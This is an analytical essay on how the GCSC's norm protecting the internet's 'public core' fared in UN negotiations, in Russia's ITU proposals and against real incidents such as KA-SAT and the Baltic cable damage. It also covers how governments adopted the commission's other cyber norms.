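The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace later counted 49 state comments on the pre-draft and found that 18 "directly or indirectly referenced the public core". This shows that many diplomats knew the idea, but not how many supported it. The commission did not list the 18 or explain what it treated as an indirect reference, so they could include a government that complained about the term.

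In a statement on the chair's next draft, the Netherlands reported that it had contacted governments with concerns and found new wording that seemed to meet their objections: "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the internet". It did not name the governments or describe their concerns. Britain is an obvious candidate, since the new wording drops both of the words it had objected to in 2019. But other governments could have had the same objection, or a different one that the new wording also met.

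Nearly all of the substitute wording still comes from the commission. The second half comes from the public core norm, and the first half, "the technical infrastructure essential to", matches the commission's norm on elections. Canada used the same phrase in its own proposal. By February 2021 the Dutch were confident enough to refer to "convergence on the exact wording". The Netherlands' *Written proposals to OEWG zero draft* (2021) proposes using the phrase in the section on threats, the discussion of norms, and the conclusions and recommendations.

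### What states agreed in 2021

The OEWG adopted its report on 12 March 2021. The final text is in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021). The part that states agreed omits the Dutch phrase but keeps two shorter references. In the section on threats, states express increasing worry about attacks on critical infrastructure that harm the internet's "general availability or integrity". In the section on norms, they agree on the need to protect critical infrastructure, "along with endeavouring to ensure the general availability and integrity of the Internet". This commits states to try to keep the internet working, which is different from committing not to interfere with it. The recommendations repeat norm 13(f) and do not mention the internet's own infrastructure.

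The term "public core" appears only in an annex that lists individual governments' proposals, where the Dutch entry reproduces the commission's sentence. The annex is part of a summary that Lauber issued on his own responsibility, so no other state endorsed the term by accepting the report. Canada's entry includes a milder restraint, that states should "consider the potentially harmful effects" of their activities on the internet's technical infrastructure, but this is not in the agreed text either.

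The commission's election norm attracted more sponsors than its public core norm. Ecuador wanted a new norm in nearly the same words as the election norm, and Pakistan called for an agreement to prohibit cyber operations against elections. Only the Netherlands has an entry that uses the term "public core".

The 25 experts finished on 28 May. Their report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021), uses the full Dutch phrase twice but never the term "public core". The experts listed attacks on "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" among their specific concerns. In their guidance on norm 13(f), they wrote that critical infrastructure "may also refer to" infrastructure that serves several states, and gave the same technical infrastructure as the example.

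| Text | Wording on the internet | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch comments on the pre-draft, 2020 | The commission's whole norm, including "public core" | Proposed guidance for norm 13(f) |
| Dutch proposals, February 2021 | "Technical infrastructure essential to" the internet's general availability or integrity | Proposed for threats, norms and recommendations |
| OEWG report, March 2021 | "Endeavouring to ensure" the internet's general availability and integrity | Conclusions on norms, but not the recommendations |
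| GGE report, May 2021 | The Dutch phrase in full | Threats, and an example under norm 13(f) |

In September 2021 the commission wrote that both reports had echoed it "in calling on states to abstain" from activities that could interfere with the internet's availability and integrity. This overstates the reports' support for the norm. A reader can infer a call to abstain from two statements in the GGE report, that critical infrastructure may include the internet's technical infrastructure and that states should not damage critical infrastructure. The OEWG report's vaguer wording supports this inference less well.

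The breadth of the agreement is more impressive than its content. The GGE included experts from China, Russia, Brazil, India and South Africa, none of which had signed the Paris Call, and the General Assembly later welcomed the group's report. France had kept the commission's phrase in the Paris Call, which about 80 governments supported, whereas the Dutch gave up the phrase and most of the prohibition to get a text that nobody opposed.

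### Why the Dutch did not ask for a twelfth norm

The UN experts call their guidance on the 2015 norms an "additional layer of understanding". Governments keep the list at 11 norms and agree on what an existing norm covers. This approach is useful to anyone with a new proposal. The General Assembly had already called on all states to be guided by the 2015 norms, which include one against damaging critical infrastructure, so the Dutch only had to argue that the internet's infrastructure was critical. They also expected to bring it under norm 13(g), which asks states to protect their own critical infrastructure.

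If the Netherlands had asked for a twelfth norm, other states would probably have asked for more, and the Netherlands could hardly have refused to discuss their requests. In the OEWG, China wanted states to take part "on equal footings" in managing the internet's resources, and Iran wanted governments to have a larger role in global decisions about them.

Norm 13(f) is stricter than the commission's text in one respect. It applies to any intentional damage to critical infrastructure, and to anything that "otherwise impairs" its service to the public, without requiring the damage to be substantial or the effects to be general.

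But a government must show that other conditions are met before norm 13(f) protects the internet. Suppose that Ruritania's intelligence service deliberately corrupts the global routing system, and 30 million people in three countries lose service for a day. This would clearly breach the commission's norm, but a diplomat relying on the UN text would first have to establish that routing is critical infrastructure. The experts wrote only that critical infrastructure "may" include it, and that each state decides what is critical "within its jurisdiction". Ruritania could answer that the global routing system is not within any state's jurisdiction.

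The diplomat would then have to show that the operation violated international law, because norm 13(f) covers only conduct contrary to a state's legal obligations. This is harder for the internet's core than for a power station. *Core concerns* (Broeders and Sukumar, 2024) points out that states have not settled who has sovereignty over global internet infrastructure or what duties they already have to one another to protect it. Ruritania could therefore claim that it broke no law and that the norm did not apply.

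The commission's final wording contains no such test, and it comes with a definition. The UN experts did not explain what "technical infrastructure" includes, so governments that agree on the phrase may disagree on whether it covers, for example, a certificate authority.

The GGE partly fixed the mismatch between norm 13(f) and the core. It recognised infrastructure that serves several states, which made it easier for a government to object when an attack elsewhere cuts off its own citizens. It also encouraged states to adopt laws and policies to ensure that any of their operations that might affect another country's critical infrastructure are consistent with the norm and subject to "comprehensive review and oversight". A government that accepted the core as critical infrastructure would then have a reason to make its intelligence services check their plans against the norm. The commission's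 own norm does not include such a procedure.

The Dutch probably made a good bargain, because the realistic alternative was no text at all. States discussed new norms for four more years without agreeing on one. Still, the argument for a separate norm had been that the core fits badly under norm 13(f), and the Dutch got the core into a UN report only by placing it under that norm.

States also used the substitute phrase, almost word for word, outside the UN. The 2022 Declaration for the Future of the Internet combined it with a promise of restraint closer to the commission's norm. According to Broeders and his co-editors, more than 65 states signed, including South Korea, which had not used the term "public core" in its own policy. China and Russia did not sign.

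### Russia makes states the guarantors

As of the summer of 2021, no agreed UN text on security contained the term "public core". Russia then used the term in a different UN body to argue for something the commission opposed.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and governments make its decisions. On 9 September 2021, Russia submitted *Risk Analysis of the Existing Internet Governance and Operational Model* to an ITU working group on internet policy. The paper argued that the internet had started as a self-organised research project and still relied on arrangements from the mid-1990s, although every state now depended on it. It said that no international legal act guaranteed the integrity and security of the internet's public core, and that the organisations running the core, such as ICANN, had no international status and no immunity from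 the laws of their host countries. The paper also argued that technology companies could not cope with the growing threats from criminals and militaries, so states "must act as guarantors of the stability and integrity of the Internet's public core".

Russia asked the ITU to consult the public on the role of states, collect governments' views on new "international legal acts", and prepare recommendations. To define the core, it attached the commission's Bratislava document in full.

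Some of the risks in the paper were real. Several organisations with worldwide functions are registered in the United States and have to obey American sanctions. A certificate provider under similar pressure could revoke certificates on which another country's websites depend. Less than six months after the paper, following Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains and RIPE NCC to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members. Russia was right that a government might try to use these organisations against an enemy, but both refused Ukraine's requests even though no treaty protected them.

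Other risks on the list had little to do with protecting a shared network. Russia objected to the encryption of domain name lookups because it makes it harder to filter traffic, block websites and intercept communications, and made much the same complaint about encryption in applications. But the commission's definition of the core, attached to the same paper, includes the cryptographic systems that secure internet transactions. Russia was therefore asking states to guarantee the core while treating some of the encryption that protects the core's users as a risk.

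The Russian paper does not specify who would run the core under the new legal acts. Broeders and his co-editors describe it as an argument for a treaty that would move control of critical internet resources from the multistakeholder model to governments. Their reading seems fair, because Russia wanted the ITU to work on the drafts, and governments would set the terms on which ICANN and the address registries operated.

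In a companion paper, the Russian Federation suggested that the consultations deal with the core's technical infrastructure and leave international information security aside. This limit was practical because the ITU is a technical agency. But a discussion on those terms would probably have excluded attacks by states, which were the reason for the norm.

### The commission's reply

The commission answered on 22 September, the day before the ITU group met, and named Russia only in the footnotes. It insisted that its norm was mainly a restraint on states. It also said the norm concerned governance "on" the internet, meaning how states and others behave when they use it, and not governance "of" the internet, such as who should run the naming and addressing systems. The commission found a similar distinction, between the "use" and the "development" of the internet, in the Tunis Agenda, the outcome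 document of a 2005 UN summit.

The document that Russia had attached also supported the argument that a government accepting the Bratislava definition accepts that the processes for setting technical standards deserve protection as they are. Three of the definition's four categories cover the processes that produce and maintain these standards, and nongovernmental bodies run most of those processes. The commission added that ICANN and the regional address registries already perform most of the core's functions, and that the norm does not imply they do so badly.

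In a footnote, the commission noted that Russia had written about the core's integrity, security, stability and resilience, while the norm and the UN reports refer to "availability and integrity". It did not explain why the difference mattered. It may matter because a government that blocks websites or shuts down its networks reduces availability first, and may even say it is acting for security and stability.

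The commission was clearly right about its intentions. Broeders had proposed a neutral zone to keep governments out, and the commission's final report treats the multistakeholder model as essential to stability. Its case was weaker on the norm's wording. The sentence diplomats quote does not mention who should run the core. Under the "knowingly allow" clause, a government could argue in good faith that it needs more authority over the network to stop attacks by others. A treaty that stopped the United States from using sanctions against ICANN would also serve the norm's purpose of restraining governments. The better objection to Russia's plan is that it would give governments more control over the operators, which the norm neither permits nor forbids.

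Russia's paper came close to the misuse of the word "public" that Britain had feared. Leaving the word out of the UN reports did not prevent this, because anyone could still quote the commission's own documents. Russia had accepted the GGE's substitute phrase in May but returned to the older term in September.

In an ITU paper of October 2023, Russia repeated that states would have to act as guarantors of the public core. In September 2025 it proposed a questionnaire that would ask governments, among other things, whether the internet or its "technical core" can be considered a global public good. Broeders had called the core a global public good to argue that states should leave it alone. Russia was still seeking agreement on basic principles, so it had evidently not obtained the treaty talks it wanted. In April 2026 the Russian Federation's *Proposal to improve the work of the Council Working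 Group* asked governments to settle their positions on internet policy before the ITU's plenipotentiary conference that year.

### The second working group, 2021 to 2025

A second OEWG, again open to all UN members, met in 11 sessions from 2021 to 2025. According to Kastelic, who studied the discussions for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, delegations spoke on rules, norms and principles more than 800 times. Most of those who addressed whether to add norms wanted to implement the 11 existing ones first. A smaller group, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, argued that voluntary norms were not enough and wanted new norms, a treaty or both.

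Delegations wanted others to recognise several kinds of infrastructure as critical, including the public core, hospitals, elections and civil aviation. Kastelic gives India, the Netherlands and Canada as examples of delegations that named the public core. The study treats "public core" and the longer UN phrase as equivalent, so it does not show which term each delegation used. India's support matters more than that of the other two because India is one of the "swing states" that Broeders most wanted to win over.

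The group did not reach consensus on any new norm. Kastelic lists more than 30 proposals, most of them from Russia, Iran and China, and a few of them on AI. Some concerned control of the internet. Russia, for example, proposed that all states play "an equal role in international internet governance", and China repeated its call for equal participation in managing internet resources. The Dutch had avoided competing with proposals like these by attaching the core to an existing norm.

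Other governments also tried to advance their causes by attaching them to existing norms, with mixed success. Britain, France and Canada, for example, supported further guidance on the supply chain norm to discourage the sale of commercial hacking tools. Australia wanted the guidance on human rights to cover the effects of cyber threats on women. The final report reflects some of the discussion of supply chains but leaves out the proposals on human rights.

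The technique also has a drawback that was less visible in 2021. Cuba and Iran argued that the 2015 norms lacked legitimacy because too few states had taken part in writing them. Anyone who doubts norm 13(f) for that reason has the same reason to doubt its guidance, although the guidance at least came after an OEWG in which every state could speak.

The most practical product of the four years was a voluntary checklist of steps for implementing each norm, which the group's chair drafted at the members' request. Singapore, Malaysia, Australia and Ireland supported it, Cuba and Iran opposed it, and the United States, Russia and Egypt had reservations. States agreed only to take note of the checklist and to continue working on it.

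### The Global Mechanism

The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cyber security, took over that work from a series of temporary groups in 2026. Under the plan agreed in 2025, states discuss norms in its plenary sessions and in smaller thematic groups. They can consider how to implement the 11 norms and whether to add others.

Governments still disagreed about the new forum's purpose when they adopted the OEWG's final report. Some expected it to discuss a binding legal regime, and others expected it to concentrate on the existing norms. Kastelic suggests discussing binding rules under international law, separately from voluntary norms. This would also help keep the two versions of the public core apart, because diplomats could discuss restraint under norm 13(f) without debating Russia's proposed guarantees at the same time.

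A twelfth norm on the core is still possible, since UN members have agreed several times that they may develop additional norms. But in 2021 they also agreed that any permanent forum should be "consensus driven", which would let a single government block the norm. Supporters have a better chance with the unfinished checklist, which they could use to ask governments whether they count the internet's technical infrastructure as critical, and whether anyone reviews their own operations against it.

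## Whether states have kept to the norm

None of the best-known attacks on the internet's infrastructure is a clear breach of the public core norm by a state. The norm may have had little to do with this, though, because it covers only intentional and substantial damage to the core's general availability or integrity, and most attacks fall short of that. In other cases, nobody has proved who was responsible or what they intended.

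| Incident | Effect | Attribution | Would it breach the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | False certificates exposed users in Iran to interception | State-linked, according to the GCSC | Arguably, but the norm did not exist yet |
| Dyn, October 2016 | Large websites unreachable for hours | Criminals or vandals | Arguably, but the norm did not exist yet |
| DNSpionage and Netnod, November 2018 to January 2019 | Altered domain records helped attackers steal credentials | State-linked, according to the GCSC | Probably not |
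| Rerouting of Crimea after 2014 and Kherson in 2022 | Local traffic passed through Russian networks | Russia | Depends on the meaning of "general" |
| KA-SAT, February 2022 | Satellite modems failed in Ukraine and the EU | Russia, according to Western governments | Probably not |
| Baltic cables, 2023 to 2025 | Repairs, but little loss of service | Disputed | Unproven, and probably too small |

### Four early cases

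In its 2021 statement, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace illustrated the threat with four past cases. It linked DigiNotar, DNSpionage and the attack on Netnod to states or their affiliates, and thought the Dyn case was probably criminal. Four cases are weak evidence for its claim that states are behind the vast majority of such interference.

The DigiNotar intruder issued more than 500 false certificates in the summer of 2011. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, encountered the false Google certificate, so someone could have read those users' email. An anonymous hacker claimed to have acted alone. The damage was deliberate, and it spread to the Netherlands when browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, whose certificates the Dutch government used on its websites. Whether the damage was "general" depends on which country's population is considered.

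Dyn was an American company that answered domain name lookups for many large websites. In October 2016 attackers flooded its servers using Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and other household devices. Broeders and Sukumar list Amazon, Slack and Netflix among the services affected. Of the four cases, this one did the most harm to general availability, and no state seems to have been involved. The commission suspected vandalism, since nobody had profited. In 2020 a participant who had been a minor at the time pleaded guilty in an American court. The attackers had been trying to take Sony's PlayStation network offline. If the norm covers only intended damage, even this attack may not have violated it.

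The DNSpionage attacks became public in November 2018, the month of the Paris Call. Kolkman told the Internet Governance Forum in 2021 that the attackers had changed domain name records to intercept traffic between users and the real sites and collect credentials. Other attackers broke into the registrar business of Netnod, a Swedish company that also runs one of the 13 root servers, and used it to reach other targets. Both groups deliberately corrupted the domain name system, but they targeted particular victims and left everyone else's lookups working. The commission's exception for operations "more limited in purpose and scope" therefore seems to cover both attacks.

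The commission used these operations to show that states endanger the core, but its own norm probably permits them. The commission described them as examples of *potential* disruption, and an attacker inside a domain name company could do far worse, but the norm covers only actual damage.

### Routes and satellites during the war in Ukraine

Kolkman told the same forum that routing errors happen all the time and that some look malicious, though malice is not always easy to prove. An engineer's typing mistake and an agency's deliberate false announcement can leave the same record. Marnix Dekker of ENISA, discussing operators' mistakes, recalled that most of Europe's mobile traffic had once passed through China.

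The motive was clearer in Myanmar in February 2021. According to Broeders and Sukumar, internet providers there tried to hijack Twitter's routes after the army ordered them to block the site during its coup. As with Pakistan's YouTube block in 2008, the aim was domestic censorship, but the method could have affected users abroad.

Russia has gone further in occupied Ukraine, where it routed traffic meant for Crimea and Kherson through its own networks, making censorship and surveillance easier. The change was substantial and general for residents but made no difference to most of the world's users. Surveillance alone would not breach the norm in any case.

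The attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat, had wider effects. It began on 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* describes how the attackers got into the network's management system and disabled modems on the ground. Ukraine's army and police used the service, as did ordinary customers across Europe. According to the German Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022), the outage disrupted maintenance in Germany's wind energy sector. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, reports that repairs required 30,000 new modems. It rates the attack's intensity at 4 out of 15 and its military significance as limited.

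The United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia for the attack in May 2022. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out any offensive cyber operations. If the Western governments are right, the attack was intentional, and it was substantial for the affected customers. It was hardly general, since it hit one part of one company's network. The commission's 2018 definition of the core did not clearly include satellites, though the wireless links it added in 2019 probably do.

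Norm 13(f) fits the KA-SAT attack better because it does not require general effects. But Russia could argue that the attack was lawful because the Ukrainian army relied on the network. An accuser could answer that the invasion itself was illegal and that the attack hit civilians in countries that were not at war.

Both sides in the war also flooded domain name servers with traffic. Broeders and Sukumar report an exponential rise in such attacks but acknowledge that most operations against the core did not seriously disturb the internet.

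### Damaged cables

In October 2023, Finland began investigating suspected sabotage of a cable to Estonia, and Sweden reported damage to another Baltic cable around the same time. Sources in Helsinki blamed Russia, but suspicion soon fell on a Chinese-owned ship that had dragged its anchor across the seabed.

In November 2024 two Baltic cables broke within about a day of each other after a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, passed over them. Swedish investigators could not determine whether the crew had acted deliberately. On Christmas Day the tanker *Eagle S* damaged a power line and several data cables between Finland and its neighbours. Finland charged the captain and two officers, but a Helsinki court ruled in October 2025 that it had no jurisdiction. On 31 December 2025 Finnish authorities seized another ship, the *Fitburg*, on suspicion of damaging a cable to Estonia.

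Operators rerouted the traffic in each case and few users noticed, so even proven sabotage might not count as substantial damage. Someone may have been testing how Europe would respond, and the norm does not cover such tests.

Cable damage is more disruptive in places with fewer cables, such as Taiwan's outlying islands. In February 2023 Chinese vessels apparently cut both cables to the Matsu Islands, leaving about 14,000 residents with very poor connections for weeks. Taiwanese officials did not claim to have proof of intent. In 2025 a Taiwanese court did find intent in a different case, and sentenced a Chinese captain to three years in prison for damaging a cable to the Penghu islands. But his conviction does not show that a government ordered the damage. To prove that China breached the norm, an accuser would have to show that it carried out the attack or knowingly allowed it.

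### Ukraine's request to cut off Russia

The most serious proposal to interfere with the core came from Ukraine. On 28 February 2022, four days into Russia's invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, help revoke the certificates of websites under them, and shut down the root servers in Russia. He argued that Russian propaganda had made the war possible and that the measures would lead people to reliable information elsewhere. The Ukrainian government sent a similar list to RIPE NCC and also asked it to withdraw its Russian members' internet addresses.

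Göran Marby, then head of ICANN, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (Neylon, 2022) quotes much of his letter. Marby wrote that ICANN's policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain unilaterally, especially at another country's request, and that doing so would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. ICANN also had no power to revoke certificates, which other organisations issue. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*, Marby added that people can get reliable information only if they have broad access to the internet. Fedorov also wanted to counter propaganda, but he thought cutting off the domains would help do that.

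On 10 March, RIPE NCC (2022) refused to withdraw the addresses. Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, wrote that it had no mandate to do so and that nobody should use the registry to "enforce political outcomes". Withdrawal would probably not have affected Russian traffic immediately, but it could have damaged the coordination on which all networks depend and made it harder for operators to tell where traffic was coming from.

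Holen did not mention the public core, and the term does not appear in the published extracts from Marby's letter. But both argued, much as Broeders does, that interfering with a shared system for national reasons harms people everywhere. They also cited the older principles that technical bodies should stay neutral and follow their members' policies. Those principles were enough to justify a refusal without any norm.

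Six days before Ukraine's request, a RIPE NCC staff member had used similar language in slides for European governments. *Protecting the “Core”* (Hogewoning, 2022) warns that sanctions make the internet's core less open and push countries towards self-reliance. It treats this as a problem of regulation and does not cite the commission's norm.

Even people from the commission did not rely on the norm when they argued against disconnecting Russia. Kaljurand and Woodcock both signed *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022), which called disconnecting a population disproportionate. The signatories thought that removing .ru would mainly hurt Russian-speaking civilians, and that Russia would respond by setting up a rival root, which other countries might copy. They proposed that experts draw up lists of Russian military and propaganda sites,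 which each network could choose to block.

*Internet Impact Brief* (Campbell and Gahnberg 2022), written for the Internet Society, assessed how much damage each request would have done. Shutting down the root servers in Russia would have had very little effect, because they are local copies and lookups would have gone to copies elsewhere. Deleting the national domains would eventually have made every name under them unreachable for users in any country. If the addresses had been withdrawn, Russian networks could have kept using them, and if RIPE NCC had then given the same addresses to someone else, traffic for the two networks would have become mixed up.

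Removing .ru would probably have been the clearest breach of the norm so far, because it would have been deliberate, stopped millions of domain names from working, and had worldwide effects. It did not happen because two private organisations refused a sympathetic government's request, and neither relied on the norm to do so.

Governments also showed some restraint. The G7's statement on sanctions against Russia made an exception for internet access, and the EU added one to its sanctions in June 2022. These exceptions are the best evidence that states held back from harming the core, because the governments gave up a means of pressure. But the governments also wanted Russians to be able to read foreign news, which gave them a reason to make the exceptions even without the norm. Sanctions still had some effect on the core. Several internet exchange points disconnected large Russian providers,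 some because of sanctions and some by choice.

### Has any government invoked the norm?

Few governments, if any, have named the public core norm when accusing another state of an attack. They had an obvious opportunity after the KA-SAT attack, which many governments condemned within a few days of one another. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) came closest, saying that the attack had disabled "critical infrastructure for Internet and communications". This wording resembles the UN experts' guidance on norm 13(f), but it does not refer to the public core.

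Other governments were less specific. The Polish foreign ministry's *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* accused Russia of violating international law and "the norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace" as a whole. The EU's declaration, published by Norway's foreign ministry as *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), emphasised "indiscriminate" outages.

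Kastelic found that in the UN working group of 2021 to 2025, some states cited wartime incidents as evidence that others were not adhering to the norms. Ukraine, Poland and the United States did this, but so did Russia and China. These complaints, too, were about the norms in general.

A government may have named the public core in a less prominent statement or in private. Still, the lack of prominent accusations that name it is striking, because the norm's supporters wanted them. In 2021, the commission called on everyone to identify and condemn interference with the core. At that year's Internet Governance Forum, Sheetal Kumar of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, urged campaigners to monitor compliance and connect governments' actions to the norm.

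The most likely explanation is that other norms are easier to use. A diplomat accusing Russia can cite the 11 UN norms, which Russia accepted, and avoid arguing over whether the damage was "general". Governments may also hesitate to publicise a standard that others could apply to their own intelligence services.

### Why compliance is hard to infer

Attribution is a political problem as well as a technical one. In the UN talks that Kastelic studied, some governments treated attribution as each state's own decision, while Russia demanded "undisputable technical facts". Cuba, China and Pakistan wanted an impartial international body to decide. No such body exists, so an accused state can deny the accusation, and other states tend to believe their allies.

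A second difficulty is that a state may leave the core alone for reasons other than the norm. Its banks, companies and armed forces use the same internet as everyone else's, and its spy agencies need the network they spy through to keep working. Broeders and Sukumar cite research suggesting that Russia had started to keep its data-wiping software from spreading across borders. Russia may have been following a norm, but it may also have feared retaliation or wanted to keep its weapons under control.

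Governments normally keep secret the attacks they considered and rejected, which are the ones we would most like to count. Evidence that a commander rejected an attack on an internet exchange point because of the norm would be far more useful than another year without an outage.

No state is known to have caused a general failure of the core since November 2017, but this is only weak evidence that the norm works. Suppose that without the norm a state would cause such a failure once every ten years on average, at random. The chance of none in these nine years would be about 41 per cent. If the norm halved the risk, the chance would be about 64 per cent, which is only about 1.6 times as high. No state is known to have caused such a failure before 2017 either, so there is no obvious improvement to attribute to the norm.

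Good engineering may explain much of the network's stability. Dekker credited the redundancy engineers had built into it, and preferred secure protocols to relying on "the good will of individual actors". In 2013 attackers targeted four large exchange points in a campaign against Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation. Traffic slowed but took other routes. If operators can absorb an attack like that, the absence of a major failure does not show that nobody tried to cause one.

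### Is the legal protection adequate?

Broeders and Sukumar argue that states have too few legal and political tools to protect the core, and that the war made the problem urgent. Broeders proposed the norm and the Dutch foreign ministry funded the research, so neither is neutral. But Broeders and Sukumar's legal argument does not depend on the norm having worked. They conclude that the norm's value so far is "political, but not legal".

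The difficulty, they explain, is that lawyers judge a cyber operation mainly by its effects on a particular state's territory. An attack on the domain name system that killed people or destroyed property on a large scale could count as an illegal use of force. Below that level, the rule against intervention protects a state only from coercion over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Elections are one such matter, so hijacking the route to another country's online voting system would probably be illegal. Running the global domain name system is not a matter for any single state to decide, so an attack on it may not violate this rule.

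States also disagree on whether they must stop attacks launched from their own territory. The United States, Britain and New Zealand dispute that any such legal duty exists in cyberspace, while Australia and Canada prefer to decide case by case. Lawyers disagree on whether a routing protocol is an "object" that humanitarian law can protect in wartime. Armed forces also use many of the same cables and routers as civilians.

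Even the norm's supporters resist the obvious solution of giving the core a special status above national jurisdiction. During the UN talks that ended in 2021, Singapore suggested calling it "supranational" infrastructure. The United States, Estonia, France and Japan, three of which had supported the commission, refused because the word implied an authority higher than the state.

This part of the argument is convincing, but the claim of urgency is weaker because most of the operations Broeders and Sukumar list did little damage to the internet as a whole. They reply that UN security talks are meant to deal with unlikely but disastrous events, and that Ukraine is unusually well connected. A country with two cables and one exchange point might cope less well, as the Matsu Islands did.

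Broeders and Sukumar want states to clarify the norm's scope and agree on how international law applies to the internet's public core. Both would help, but Russia and China would take part in the talks and could push for more state control. Broeders and Sukumar accept that talks with that outcome could be counterproductive. Better routing security carries less of that risk and protects against both accidents and unknown attackers. But it would not stop a government from pressing ICANN to delete a rival's domain, so some political agreement is still necessary.

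They also warn that if states do not respond to attacks on the core, others may conclude that such attacks are acceptable. Like Broeders in 2015, they expect a norm to make violations easier to condemn even if it cannot prevent them. After KA-SAT, governments could have cited the norm to condemn the attack, but they mostly chose broader terms, partly because the attack did not fit the norm well.

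## Why some nongovernmental proposals were adopted and others were not

Governments treated the GCSC's eight proposed norms, including the public core norm, very differently. Norms requiring companies and other organisations to secure their systems have close counterparts in binding EU law, while those that would have restrained intelligence agencies mostly became suggestions or disappeared. These differences reflect what governments would have had to give up under each norm more than the quality of its drafting, which campaigners often credit for a norm's success.

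### The other seven norms

The commission published its second norm, on elections, in May 2018. Under it, states and everyone else should not carry out or tolerate cyber operations meant to disrupt the technical systems that elections and referendums need. The norm covers voter rolls and voting software but leaves out most of what had made election interference a diplomatic issue. *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core* (2021) describes the Russian operation against the 2016 US election as two thefts of emails for publication and a campaign by impostors on social media, none of which disrupted a voting system.

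The remaining six norms came out together in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Norms Through Singapore* (2018):

- Nobody should tamper with products in development or production if this may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. An agency may still intercept and alter a few devices in order to spy on a military target.
- Nobody should hijack other people's devices to build botnets, the networks of infected machines that attackers use to flood a target, as they did with Dyn. Police may still install software on the devices of a specific suspect.
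- Governments should have a public procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws they know about, and should normally disclose them. Individual decisions may stay secret.
- Companies whose products matter to the stability of cyberspace should put security first, take reasonable steps to avoid serious flaws, and fix the ones that people find later.
- Governments should use laws and other measures to ensure basic "cyber hygiene", meaning routine precautions such as installing updates.
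- Private parties should not carry out offensive operations, including "hacking back" at an attacker, and governments should stop those that do.

Some of these norms described what a few governments already did. For example, the United States had recently issued a new version of its procedure for reviewing software flaws, and the commission presented it as part of a trend.

### How far each norm got

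The last column of the table shows the highest of the six adoption levels that several states reached together. It counts only what governments did after the commission published each norm, whether or not the commission was the reason.

| GCSC norm | Paris Call, 2018 | EU texts | UN reports, 2021 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public core | Nearly the same words, as a shared aim | Duty to protect it in law, restraint only in a declaration | Different words, as an example under norm 13(f) | Codification of protection, restatement of restraint |
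| Elections | Same subject, different words | Promise of restraint in the 2022 declaration | Electoral processes, as an example under norm 13(f) | Restatement |
| Tampering | Supply chain security only | Duties on suppliers, none on agencies | National bans on hidden functions, as an option | Restatement of a 2015 UN norm |
| Botnets | Nothing specific | Criminal law from 2013 | Nothing specific | None |
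| Government review of software flaws | General support for disclosure, in the preamble | Disclosure policies, no duty on agencies | Policies for handling flaws, as an option | Mention |
| Secure products | Similar aim | Binding duties on manufacturers | Security rules for vendors, as an option | Codification |
| Cyber hygiene | Similar aim | Binding duty on important organisations | Nothing specific | Codification |
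| No private attacks | Covers hacking back only | Criminal law from 2013 | General duties on proxies and territory | Endorsement |

The proposals on product security and cyber hygiene were adopted most fully. The Cyber Resilience Act, which became EU law in 2024, requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable flaws and to supply security updates. NIS2 requires organisations in important sectors to practise basic cyber hygiene. The EU had been moving towards such rules for years, so it would probably have passed them without the nongovernmental commission's proposals.

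The government experts used optional wording when they took up proposals that would restrain governments themselves, such as the norms on tampering and software flaws. In their 2021 report, published by the United Nations, they wrote that states "could consider" policies to guide decisions about software flaws. The commission had proposed much the same procedure, but it also wanted governments to disclose flaws by default. The experts kept the procedure and left out the presumption of disclosure, which was the part most likely to change what an agency does. They also wrote that states "can consider" prohibiting hidden functions that compromise confidentiality. Such a prohibition would be wider than the commission's tampering norm, which tolerates targeted espionage, but it is optional.

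Botnets are the only subject on which none of these texts has a specific provision. The 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems already dealt with criminals who build botnets, so the norm proposed by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace mainly added a limit on governments. In its final report, the commission narrowed the norm from "others'" devices to those of "the general public", but this apparently won no additional support.

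### Does the Paris Call reflect five of the eight?

Four days after the launch of the Paris Call, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace announced that the Call included six of its norms but named only five: the public core, elections, secure products, hygiene and hacking back. A June 2019 briefing for governments at ICANN gave the number as "5 out of 8" without listing the norms.

Five is a fair count of the subjects that the commission's norms share with the French Foreign Ministry's text of the Paris Call, though one could argue for a sixth because the Call mentions the supply chain, which the tampering norm also concerns. But only the public core principle reproduces the commission's wording. The election principle covers "malign interference by foreign actors" in electoral processes, which is broader than an attack on voting systems, but supporters promise only to strengthen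 their capacity to prevent it. The principle on private attacks is narrower than the commission's norm because it covers only hacking back, not every offensive operation. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, welcomed this principle on the Paris Call website but found the area "fraught with ambiguity" and feared that the prohibition might apply to legitimate security testing.

The dates also weaken the claim if it means that France took all five from the commission. According to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, the commissioners agreed on five further norms in Singapore on 20 September 2018. They published six in November, the month Macron launched the Call. The French drafters may have seen the norms on products, hygiene and private attacks before publication, because their ministry was a partner of the commission.

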